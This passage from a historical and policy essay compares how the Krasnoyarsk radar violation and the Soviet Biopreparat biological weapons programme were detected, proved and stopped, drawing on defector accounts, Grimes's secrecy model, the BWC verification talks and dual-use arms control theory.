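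CISSM counts only four people who "know everything" in 1990: Gorbachev, the defence minister Dmitri Yazov, the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, and Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo. Even Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, could be wrong about who else had been told. He believed that Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, knew nothing of the programme. This may have been true in 1988, but documents Hoffman published show that Shevardnadze was taking part in the cover-up by 1990.

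Outsiders know least about the Defence Ministry's own institutes. Zilinskas points out that the officers and officials who ran the military side have never spoken about it except to deny it. Most of what outsiders do know comes from Biopreparat scientists, who learned it from military colleagues while working together or in relaxed moments. If neither Pasechnik nor Alibek had defected, the West might still know very little about either Biopreparat or the military institutes.

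### Why nobody had spoken

Pasechnik was the first scientist or technician to defect from Biopreparat in its fifteen years of existence, according to Alibek and Handelman. Other Soviet insiders had already talked, including Arkady Shevchenko, a senior diplomat at the United Nations who defected in 1978. CISSM cites him in support of the view that Moscow signed the Convention as a cynical deception, but as a diplomat he could not have described what went on inside a laboratory.

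Most of Biopreparat's staff could not have described the whole programme either. CISSM distinguishes three levels of knowledge. The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of its work. Staff who needed to know more were told the "closed legend", that the institute was developing defences against biological weapons. Only people with F clearance were officially told that the programme was developing weapons for attack. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

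Many others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, one of Biopreparat's founders, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand it. When Alibek claimed at the Foreign Ministry that a suspect plant made biological pesticides, a department chief named Nikita Smidovich told him to stop lying. But Smidovich could not prove anything, and a guess was of little use to a foreign government that already had its own suspicions.

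Some of the scientists may not have known that they were breaking a treaty. Managers told staff at the Defence Ministry's institutes about the Convention and assured them that the Americans were violating it. Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about it, and Pasechnik said that he was unaware of the breach for a long time. They have an obvious motive for saying so. Still, *Pravda* reported the Convention's entry into force without printing Article I, which contained the ban, so a Soviet biologist could have read the newspaper regularly without learning of the ban.

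Others knew roughly what they were doing and thought it was right. Alibek was a doctor, and for a long time he saw no conflict between his oath and his work. Pasechnik carried on for years because he believed the country had to keep up with the Americans. When he stopped believing this, he tried to move his institute towards medicine. But the authorities would not let him test a compound he hoped would treat cancer, and used it in weapons research instead.

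The people who knew most about the programme also had the most to lose by defecting. Alibek earned as much as a government minister and had a driver, two bodyguards and privileges that money could not buy. Pasechnik had an institute and its budget, but by 1989 he expected to lose them soon because scientists in weapons programmes had to retire at fifty-five. At fifty-one, he told Alibek that he was unsure whether he had accomplished what he wanted. These concerns may partly explain why he defected when he did, though Alibek recorded the conversation ten years later, when he already knew that Pasechnik had defected.

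Surveillance made speaking dangerous. Each institute had two KGB departments, which controlled its security, records and communications. The KGB commander at headquarters was a close friend of Alibek's, which probably made it harder to confide in anyone. After Pasechnik disappeared, the minister in charge of the medical industry warned Alibek that he might become the scapegoat for having approved the trip. Gorbachev ordered no punishments, but managers who could expect to be blamed for a defection had good reason not to let people who knew secrets travel abroad. At the damage-control meeting, one official proposed killing Pasechnik, and a KGB colonel cut the discussion short, which Alibek took to mean that the KGB didn't need advice from amateurs.

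A scientist who did get abroad usually left family behind in the Soviet Union. Pasechnik's wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow when his travelling companion landed without him. She and the children eventually joined him in Britain, but he could not have counted on that when he entered the embassy. Alibek left with his wife and children after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Soviet Union also had no parliamentary committee that supervised weapons programmes and no newspaper that would have printed such a story. Pasechnik could complain only to the people who gave him his orders. A scientist who wanted to expose the programme therefore had to reach a foreign government, which in practice meant defecting during a trip abroad.

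It is hard to say which of these obstacles mattered most. Two known insiders defected in 1992, compared with one in more than fifteen years before that, which suggests that fear and closed borders had held people back. But the collapse of the Soviet Union also removed the country these scientists thought they were defending, so a loss of belief would have produced the same pattern.

### One defector in 465,000 person-years

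A rough estimate shows how rare Pasechnik's decision was, and how little a government can rely on someone like him turning up, whether the secret is a weapons programme or a forbidden AI project. Suppose that Biopreparat employed 30,000 people, near the bottom of the published range, from its creation in April 1974 until October 1989:

30,000 people × 15.5 years = 465,000 person-years

With one senior defector, this comes to one in 465,000 person-years, or about two per million people per year.

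The figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single defection. If defections happened at random and at a steady rate, a 95 per cent interval for that rate would run from about one in 18 million person-years to one in 83,000. The size of the workforce is also uncertain. Biopreparat began small, so 30,000 is too many for the early years. If its staff had grown steadily from nothing to that number, the total number of person-years would be half as large. But the Los Angeles Times article *From bioweapons lab, a formula for peace* gives about 60,000 scientists and technicians for the whole programme at its peak, and counting them all for the full period would double the total.

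A bigger problem is that most of these people had little to reveal. If the proportion with F clearance at Vector was typical, only about 214 of the 30,000 officially knew that the programme was offensive:

30,000 × 30 ÷ 4,200 ≈ 214 people

214 × 15.5 ≈ 3,300 person-years

Counting only people with the clearance, the rate is one defector per 3,300 person-years, about 140 times the first estimate. This is probably too high, because Domaradskij's remark implies that people without the clearance could work out a good deal for themselves. But the first estimate makes Soviet scientists look far more discreet than they were, because it includes technicians who thought they were making vaccines and so had no secret to keep.

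### Grimes's model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal *PLOS ONE*, offers a more formal way to estimate how long a secret should last. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings. For a group of constant size, his model has two steps:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Here p is the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, and N is the number of people. The first line gives φ, the chance that at least one of them leaks that year. The second gives L, the chance that the secret has come out after t years.

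Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: PRISM, the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave rates of 4.09, 4.20 and 245 per million people per year.

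With the lowest rate, the result for Biopreparat is:

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^30,000 ≈ 0.1155

L = 1 − e^(−0.1155 × 15.5) ≈ 0.83

The model therefore gives odds of about five to one that someone would have exposed the programme by October 1989. On these assumptions, the secret lasted longer than expected, but not astonishingly long.

This estimate depends more on the PRISM case than it appears to. Grimes got his lowest rate by assuming that 30,000 people, the entire staff of the NSA, kept PRISM secret for six years. Because the assumed size of Biopreparat is the same, the calculation reduces to 1 − 0.5^(15.5 ÷ 6), which is also 0.83. It only estimates how likely a leak would have been if Soviet weapons scientists had leaked as readily as American intelligence staff, who did not live in a police state.

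The formula also wrongly treats the yearly chance of at least one leak as the average number of leaks per year, so it can never give more than one leak a year, however large the group. Using the average, p × N, raises the result for Biopreparat only from 0.83 to 0.85.

A more serious mistake affected groups whose size changes. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. By early February 2016 readers were discussing a basic mathematical flaw on the journal's website, and one of them, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), asked whether much would be left of the paper without the faulty material. That March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of the yearly risks over time, written as an integral:

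L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

For a constant workforce, the corrected formula gives the same answer as before. But Biopreparat grew, and if its staff rose steadily from zero to 30,000, the formula gives only about 0.60. The programme's survival until 1989 then looks fairly ordinary.

The choice of rate matters far more than these refinements. At the FBI laboratory's rate of 245 per million, exposure within 15.5 years would have been almost certain. Applying the lowest rate to the 214 people with clearance gives a chance of about 1 per cent, but this mixes two ways of counting, because Grimes calculated that rate by dividing by everyone at the NSA, including people who had never heard of PRISM. He explained that he did this to keep his estimate of p low.

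The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes this one of his main objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), arguing that an institution's size shows very little about how many of its employees could expose a particular secret. He also objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that never did, and leaving them out makes leaks look more common than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. Some of the conspiracy theories Hagen doesn't want dismissed out of hand are far-fetched, but his objection about the sample is sound. It applies equally to the estimate of one in 465,000, which exists only because Pasechnik defected.

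Grimes later restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* and called it "memoryless", meaning that each person's chance of leaking stays the same however long the secret has lasted. The defections of 1992 fit this model badly, because they came soon after the state that had enforced the secrecy disappeared.

The model also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen replies that leaks and confessions often fail to expose a secret because outsiders can't tell whether to believe them. Governments believed Pasechnik within months but kept what he told them secret. The Spectator (1993) named him that January, more than three years after he reached the embassy in Paris, and noted that the British press had never mentioned him before.

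## From accusation to admission and inspection

The Soviet government admitted in October 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty, a little over six years after American analysts spotted it. It then tore the radar down. Russia admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992, less than three years after Pasechnik defected, but foreign inspectors have never been inside the Defence Ministry institutes at the centre of the programme.

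### Stalemate over the radar

The Standing Consultative Commission could not settle the dispute over the radar's purpose because it had no inspectors to send to the site. The Reagan administration therefore also raised the radar at meetings between ministers and between Reagan and Gorbachev, and set out its charges in reports to Congress. In the January 1984 report, it called the radar almost certainly a violation, and in the next report, in February 1985, it called the radar a violation without qualification.

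Making the charge public put pressure on Moscow but also made a quiet settlement harder. A West European ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to make the Soviets admit a major violation and the Soviets just as determined not to.

By 1988 the Americans had little use for the Commission. That year Reagan approved *National Security Decision Directive 313* (published in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's series of historical documents), which contained instructions for the treaty's third five-year review. It required the American delegates to finish within a week, avoid technical discussions and tell the Soviet side that the Commission did not need to meet a second time that year. They also had to reject a Soviet proposal to sort radars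 into types by their characteristics. American officials thought that the features a satellite could observe would give only "ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for early warning or missile defence. Their objection was reasonable, but it meant that no exchange of data was likely to clear the radar of suspicion.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress and several of their staff tour the Krasnoyarsk radar site and take photographs, which was extraordinary for a secret military installation. The visitors thought the construction was shoddy, but the Los Angeles Times remarked that this added little to what Americans already knew. The few Soviet officials who discussed the radar privately called it an embarrassment, so the newspaper wondered whether the tour was a way of acknowledging a mistake without saying so. The visit couldn't settle much, because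 nobody disputed where the radar stood.

Construction stopped soon afterwards, although sources differ on when. Most date the halt to 1987. The American instructions of 1988 mention a "current slowdown", and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988. Work may have wound down over a year or so. The date did not affect the American position that even a complete freeze would leave the violation in place.

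### Why Washington insisted on demolition

The Soviet Union made a series of offers over the next two years, each of which gave up a little more of the radar.

| Date | Soviet offer | American response |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | Slow or stop construction | Not enough to correct the violation |
| By September 1988 | Dismantle the radar if both sides agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for a fixed period | No such agreement was in sight |
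| September 1988 | Turn the radar into an international centre for space research | Acceptable only if no large phased-array radar remained |
| September 1988 | Replace the transmitting antenna with a dish | Both antennas and both buildings had to go |
| October 1988 | Give the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences and discuss altering or dismantling parts of it | Unsatisfactory |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the station completely | This met the American demand |

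Gorbachev announced the space-research proposal in a speech at Krasnoyarsk in September 1988. Later that month Eduard Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, pressed it on George Shultz, the American Secretary of State. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States, Shevardnadze said scientists from the United States, India, Japan and elsewhere could use the building, and any parts that broke the treaty could be removed. He asked why anyone would destroy a radar that could serve science. He also warned that the United States would have trouble explaining a refusal to the public.

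Shultz answered that the treaty restricted large radars because they take so long to build that the other side would see the construction and have years to respond. He said a finished radar at Krasnoyarsk would remove most of that warning time even if scientists were using it, because the Soviet government could take it back. He would accept a research centre on the site, and did not object to the Soviet Union salvaging equipment for use elsewhere, provided that the radar itself was gone.

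In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, his advisers Nitze and Timbie used this reasoning to propose two tests for any solution. The site must have no early-warning capability left, and rebuilding a forbidden radar there must take as long as building one would have when the treaty was negotiated. Under these tests, the Soviets would have to destroy the two antennas and the buildings that held them, but could perhaps keep the power supply and some support structures. The review instructions had been tougher and called for the "explosive destruction" of the foundations as well.

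The two tests also show what was wrong with replacing the transmitter with a dish. Viktor Karpov, then head of a Foreign Ministry directorate, called this a "radical solution" that would remove any worry about early warning. But Nitze and Timbie pointed out that Article VI(b) restricts all early-warning radars, not just phased-array ones, and that some dish radars can provide early warning. Karpov's plan would also have kept the receiver, the larger of the two buildings.

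A smaller dispute was easier to settle because the Soviet Union had less to give up. It had moved two radars, known in the West as Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, from a missile-defence test range to an electronics plant at Gomel, in what is now Belarus. When American officials visited in December 1987, the plant's staff openly showed them the plans, but the treaty did not allow such radars at Gomel for any purpose. Shevardnadze denied any violation there and said that one of the radars was just a van. He also said that the matter could be settled quickly, and in October 1988 his government offered to destroy the components.

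### The counter-charge about Thule and Fylingdales

Soviet officials responded by accusing the United States of violating the treaty. The United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array ones. Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's own territory, and neither site was on American territory.

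Karpov put the case well in the September 1988 talks. When the treaty was signed, he said, Thule and Fylingdales had five radars between them, none of them phased-array. The new radars far exceeded the treaty's power limit of three million watt-square metres. The United States could legally have built them in Connecticut, he said, but not in Greenland or England.

Shultz replied that the treaty exempted both sites because their radars already existed in 1972, and that it allowed each side to modernise such radars. Shevardnadze accepted that modernisation was legal but asked to see Thule, as the members of Congress had seen Krasnoyarsk. Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say." He meant that the radar's legality depended on the site's history rather than its appearance, but the answer was awkward coming from a government that had been demanding explanations for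 five years.

The Soviet argument about the wording was reasonable, because replacing a dish with a far more powerful phased-array radar stretches the meaning of "modernise". The American side had the stronger argument about the treaty's purpose, because Shultz could point out that the sites in Greenland and Yorkshire were both far from the United States. Radars there could not track warheads down to targets in the American interior, whereas Krasnoyarsk faced the Soviet interior.

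Soviet officials were inconsistent about whether they wanted a trade. In September 1988 Shevardnadze pointed out that Gorbachev had not made his offer conditional on one. A few weeks later Gennady Gerasimov, the government spokesman, said the Soviet Union wanted similar steps at the two American radars in return. Reagan had already instructed his delegates to reject any exchange, and the United States went ahead with both radars.

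### Shevardnadze's admission

In December 1988 the president-elect, George H. W. Bush, asked whether Gorbachev's statement that the radar was "being dismantled" contained anything new. Reagan's staff told him it did not. An *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States records this exchange and Reagan's diary entry for 18 January 1989, two days before he left office. Reagan wrote that the administration considered the radar a serious breach but had no time to declare it a "material breach", the legal term for a violation grave enough to let the other party suspend or end a treaty.

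Shevardnadze conceded in September 1989, when he met Bush's Secretary of State, James Baker, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming. Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, says Shevardnadze told Baker that the station was an early-warning radar, that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and to save money, and that it would be dismantled. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly" violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*.

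Shevardnadze also said that the country's leaders had taken some time to learn "the whole truth" about the radar, which implied that the military had misled them. That may have been true in 1985, when he became foreign minister. It is less convincing for the later years, since Vitaly Katayev, who was on the Central Committee's own staff, had written his note conceding the violation in December 1986. In talks in September 1988, Shevardnadze had asked Shultz to "imagine" that the radar was a violation and then argued that the Soviet offers would deal with it, which suggests that he already knew it was one.

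### What gave Washington leverage

The radar put at risk two treaties that the Soviet leadership wanted. The first was the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which it was negotiating with the United States to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The United States said repeatedly that it would not conclude START while the violation remained. The second was the ABM Treaty, the main legal obstacle to Reagan's missile-defence programme. If the United States declared a material breach, it would have grounds for leaving that treaty. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling the radar was saving the ABM Treaty and opening the way to a strategic arms agreement. He was answering complaints, apparently from the military, that the government was neglecting Soviet interests.

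American officials credited their own firmness. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the 1990 compliance report, in which the government said its "uncompromising demand for strict adherence" was producing results. That firmness probably did help, but the threat was narrower than it sounded, because Reagan signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 while the radar was still standing.

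The Soviet Union could also spare the radar, which was unfinished and had never operated. The gap in coverage it was meant to fill posed little danger. Gorbachev could blame the decision to build it on Brezhnev's government, as Shevardnadze did with the invasion of Afghanistan in the speech where he admitted the violation. If the radar had been essential to Soviet defences, the same American pressure might well have failed.

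### Private protests about the weapons programme

Shevardnadze told parliament that it was "very important not to hide" mistakes, "but to admit and correct them." Pasechnik defected in the same month, and within a year Shevardnadze was helping to hide a much larger violation.

Britain and the United States more likely made their first joint protest in May 1990 than in mid-March, the date Leitenberg gives, because Bush and Margaret Thatcher seem to have authorised it only in April, and Lev Zaikov sent Gorbachev his selective history of the programme in May. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when Bush, Thatcher, their ministers or other senior officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze to close the programme. Gorbachev told Bush, Thatcher and Baker that it did not exist, although Politburo papers show that he knew it did.

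Leitenberg offers some reasons for Gorbachev's behaviour. The military habitually lied to him. In those months he was also dealing with German reunification, food shortages, independence movements in the Baltic republics and Boris Yeltsin's challenge for power. He had begun to rely on hardliners for support, and ending the weapons programme would have meant confronting them. These reasons explain his inaction better than his lying, though once he had denied the programme to Bush, any admission would have exposed his own lie.

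The United States had refused to conclude START until the Soviet Union dealt with the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar. That pressure had worked, but Western governments did not apply it over biological weapons. Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991, while Gorbachev was still denying a secret programme to make plague and smallpox weapons. The signing came at the end of the period in which Leitenberg counts those fifteen appeals.

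Bush and Thatcher presumably feared that a public accusation would weaken Gorbachev and sink the treaty in the Senate. Secrecy also protected what Pasechnik had told them. Those were serious reasons, but they meant that Gorbachev faced no public consequences for his denials. By contrast, American newspapers had reported on the radar within weeks of its discovery.

### The visits of 1991

The private protests produced one concession. In January 1991 a team of British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes, at Leningrad, Obolensk, Lyubuchany near Moscow, and Koltsovo. Alibek, whose task force had spent years preparing sites for such a visit, accompanied them as a host.

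David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, described the visits in the *Verification Yearbook* for 2002. At Obolensk the hosts kept the team out of some laboratories, saying that anyone who entered would have to go into quarantine. There was a scuffle over access to a steel test chamber that the visitors suspected was used for explosions. In Leningrad the staff said the milling machines were for grinding salt. At Koltsovo a member of the technical staff told the visitors the institute was working with smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted him. The World Health Organization had authorised the Soviet Union to keep the virus only at an institute in Moscow.

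The visitors did not believe what they heard, but they could not prove much. Each explanation was possible on its own, and the hosts decided which rooms the visitors could enter. The most damaging evidence came from the technician at Koltsovo, who had not given the approved answer. Visitors who could question staff privately and take samples would have been much harder to deceive.

In December 1991 a Soviet delegation that included Alibek made the return visit, touring four American sites. Among them were Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American weapons programme, and the former production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that he saw no sign of an active programme, and that this ended his remaining belief in the reason he had been given for his work. His superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans. He resigned soon afterwards and was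 in the United States by the following autumn.

### Yeltsin and the Trilateral Statement

Yeltsin took over from Gorbachev at the end of 1991 and had not denied the offensive programme himself. According to Leitenberg, the United States forced him to admit publicly that it had existed and had continued until March 1992. He promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would abolish it and dismiss the officers who had run it. He issued a decree in April, but the officers stayed in their posts, including those who had advised him in January to continue the programme.

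After more defections, the American and British governments concluded that work was still under way in September 1992, and they pressed Russia into a joint agreement, the Trilateral Statement. It allowed each side to visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews with staff. The visitors of January 1991 had lacked these powers. The statement's wording on military sites was weaker, leaving a working group to arrange visits on the basis that all three countries would open theirs. Leitenberg nevertheless describes the statement as a Russian commitment to open the Defence Ministry's facilities too.

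Western teams visited several more civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited civilian sites in the West. One of the Western sites was a plant at Vigo, Indiana, which the U.S. Army had built for biological weapons in the Second World War and Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The Russian interest in it was understandable, because Soviet planners had kept the same kind of plant, an antibiotics factory with a military past, at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

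The parties never agreed on rules for the military visits. Leitenberg says Russian negotiators wrecked the talks between 1993 and 1996. Yeltsin had lost interest long before the talks ended, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Because the visits were to be reciprocal, the Russian side could easily stall by asking for access to Western military sites that no Western government would readily grant. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the START negotiation that had given it a reason to concede on Krasnoyarsk was over.

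Three Defence Ministry institutes therefore stayed closed, and Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether they were still working on weapons. He was also troubled by a 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the weapons Russia should develop. The list also included "wave" and "psychophysical" weapons, so Putin may have been speaking loosely about future technology. Still, the Convention forbids biological weapons that act on genes, and the Russian government never withdrew or clarified the remark.

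### Verifying the Convention in 2026

The American government still treats the matter as open. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports an earlier State Department finding that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to comply with their commitments on biological weapons. In recent years the department has said outright that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Its *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* again covers Russia under the Convention, along with China, North Korea and Iran. Russia denies the charge. Outsiders must decide how far to trust an American accusation based on secret intelligence, much as they did before 1989.

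Russia has made its own accusations. Its Defence Ministry has said since 2022 that the United States funded laboratories in Ukraine to develop components of biological weapons. Ukraine denies this, and the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information of any violation. That autumn Russia took the accusation to the Security Council, in the first use of the Convention's complaint procedure. The Council rejected its proposal for an investigation, and only China voted with it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that in 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, was still complaining that Washington and Kyiv had not answered. The newspaper also mentions material about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens, which Tulsi Gabbard released in June 2026 as she was leaving her post as US director of national intelligence. A list of laboratories does not prove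 Russia's accusation without evidence of what the work was for.

The Convention itself still has no inspectors. Its members spent the 1990s negotiating a legally binding verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the Convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's daily reports from Geneva, explains that the group decides by consensus, so any one country can block its report. It also reports that most delegations broadly support the current draft, but that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

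The draft's main step on verification is to have the Convention's 2027 review conference set up another group to study the subject; it would not create inspections. Even the terms of that study are in dispute. According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), the chair's draft repeats a phrase from 2022, "possible legally-binding measures". Critics of this wording say no effective verification system could be voluntary, while others say voluntary measures could reinforce a legally binding core. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Others want it to cover the whole Convention, including the provisions on sharing technology for peaceful purposes.

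By the end of August 2026 the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure overstates their progress, because the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, including how far later work should depend on consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that countries also disagree about trade controls. Some want easier access to biological technology, and others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons. The group has one week left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie quotes the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

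President Trump also proposed a technical remedy at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. He said that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* considers what such a system could do under the existing rules. The system could compare the reports that governments file each year with other public information, such as budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. It could then flag anything odd, such as a laboratory that suddenly publishes much less, for a person to examine.

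This could save analysts a great deal of reading, but the least information is available where it is most needed. In one recent year, 113 countries filed reports, and 74 of them kept theirs restricted. A system that relied on the public reports would examine the most open countries. A government that is hiding a programme can also file false reports, or none.

Such a system probably would not have exposed Biopreparat. The Soviet state controlled what its biologists published, and it had truthful civilian reasons for buying fermenters and hiring staff. A good system might have detected gaps in the publications and raised suspicions earlier, but Western intelligence already had suspicions in 1975. It lacked the right to enter the buildings and question the staff, and the Georgetown article accepts that software cannot create that right without the members' agreement.

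### What "resolved" meant

Nitze and Timbie's two tests made clear what would settle the radar dispute. Once the Soviet Union had demolished the antennas and their buildings, the site could not provide early warning, and a replacement would take years to build and be visible to American satellites throughout. The Americans did not have to trust Shevardnadze's account of who had known what, or find out why Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister in 1979, had chosen the site.

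By the same tests, nobody fully resolved the biological case. American and European governments paid to convert Biopreparat's plants and the Agriculture Ministry's to civilian work, and their staff visited often enough to be confident that the work was legitimate. Leitenberg thinks that this succeeded, and that almost nothing leaked from the programme to other countries. But a vaccine factory can be converted back to weapons work, and much faster than anyone can build a radar. The West had refused to let the Soviet Union convert the radar to peaceful use because that conversion could also be reversed. Demolishing the plants was hardly an option, since Russia needed the medicines and unemployed weapons scientists might have gone to work for someone else. Outsiders could therefore be confident only as long as they kept visiting, and they never had that confidence about the military institutes.

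## Why the radar was easier to detect than the weapons programme

A government may notice a treaty violation years before it can prove the violation to anyone else, and proof doesn't always stop the violation. Whether the radar was easier to catch than the weapons programme depends on whether "catching" means noticing, proving or stopping a violation.

| Step | Krasnoyarsk radar | Biological weapons programme |
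|---|---|---|
| Noticed | July 1983: American analysts spot it in satellite photographs | September 1975: a newspaper reports that American intelligence suspects several plants. October 1989: Pasechnik describes Biopreparat |
| Proved to others | April 1987: a commercial satellite picture confirms the location. October 1989: the Soviet government admits the violation | April 1990: Pasechnik's account has convinced the American and British leaders. September 1992: Russia admits the violation |
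| Stopped | 1987–88: construction halts. After October 1989: demolition | April 1992: Yeltsin orders an end, which outsiders have never confirmed at the Defence Ministry's institutes |

In 1975, within six months of the Convention's entry into force, American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union had biological weapons plants. It took almost four years to spot the radar after the Soviet government approved its site. The existence of a weapons programme was therefore not especially hard to notice, but the early suspicions concerned only a few buildings, and the analysts' best clue, military ownership, led them away from Biopreparat.

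Proof of the weapons programme was much harder to get. More than fourteen years passed between that first newspaper report and the evidence that convinced George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher, who then kept it secret. Soviet officials never disputed where the radar stood or which way it faced, so from the summer of 1983 anyone with a map and a copy of the treaty could see that Moscow needed to explain the radar.

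### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, on whether the military and civilian versions are developed and produced differently, on how armed forces deploy it, and on how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

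States need closer monitoring to detect cheating when a banned weapon is hard to distinguish from permitted technology. But close monitoring is dangerous if the weapon's technology is also widely used for other purposes, because inspectors will learn about much more than the weapon. Inspectors checking a drone factory for armed models, for example, also learn how the country makes its other drones.

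Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies this way. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few technical obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships. States can agree, but avoid or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections and sometimes accept them | 5 cases, including biotechnology since 1953. Agreements nearly always fail |

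Biopreparat shows why modern biotechnology falls in the last group. Its factories could switch from making medicines to making weapons, and it ran the country's production of medicines and vaccines, so a thorough inspector would have had to visit much of that industry.

The classification is open to question, however. Vaynman and Volpe note that armed forces confine both biological and chemical agents to specialised units with narrow missions. They count chemical technology as having few military uses, and states did agree on inspections for chemical weapons in 1993. Unlike chemicals, microbes multiply, so a cheater can keep a small sample and grow more later, while a chemical arsenal has to exist in bulk. That makes biological weapons harder to detect, but it has nothing to do with how widely armies use them.

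Vaynman and Volpe do not include early-warning radars among their 29 cases, because they count only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Their closest category is strategic air defence, which they consider widely used and easy to tell apart from civilian technology. The Krasnoyarsk radar was easy to tell apart, since no civilian building looks much like it, but such radars were not widely used. The Soviet Union had only a handful, so a visitor would have learned little about the rest of its armed forces. This may be one reason the Soviet government let members of Congress photograph the site in 1987.

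The ABM Treaty distinguished early-warning radars from space-tracking radars, rather than military radars from civilian ones, and it was hard to tell which kind Krasnoyarsk was. The negotiators had avoided most of this difficulty by restricting where early-warning radars could be built and which way they could face.

How easily outsiders can recognise a violation therefore depends on the treaty's wording as well as on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe point out that states sometimes narrow an agreement to what they can observe, as they did in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession.

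The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention had no rule available that was both as easy to obey and as easy to check as the one on where early-warning radars could be built. Hardly anyone needs such a radar in the middle of a country, so the radar rule restricted little legitimate activity. A limit on the total volume of a country's fermenters would have restricted honest drug makers, while a cheater could have stayed just below it. A ban on spraying microbes outdoors would have been more practical, and would have made the test range in the Aral Sea harder to justify. However, farmers spray some bacteria as pesticides, and a satellite could not have identified what was in the cloud.

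### What access gives away

Inspectors could in principle recognise violations if states let them look at everything. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. In their account, states hold back because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to attack the country or win an arms race against it.

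They set this out as a model in which one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps a promise not to arm if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a year's work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the advantage of having the weapon over being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the year's work. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

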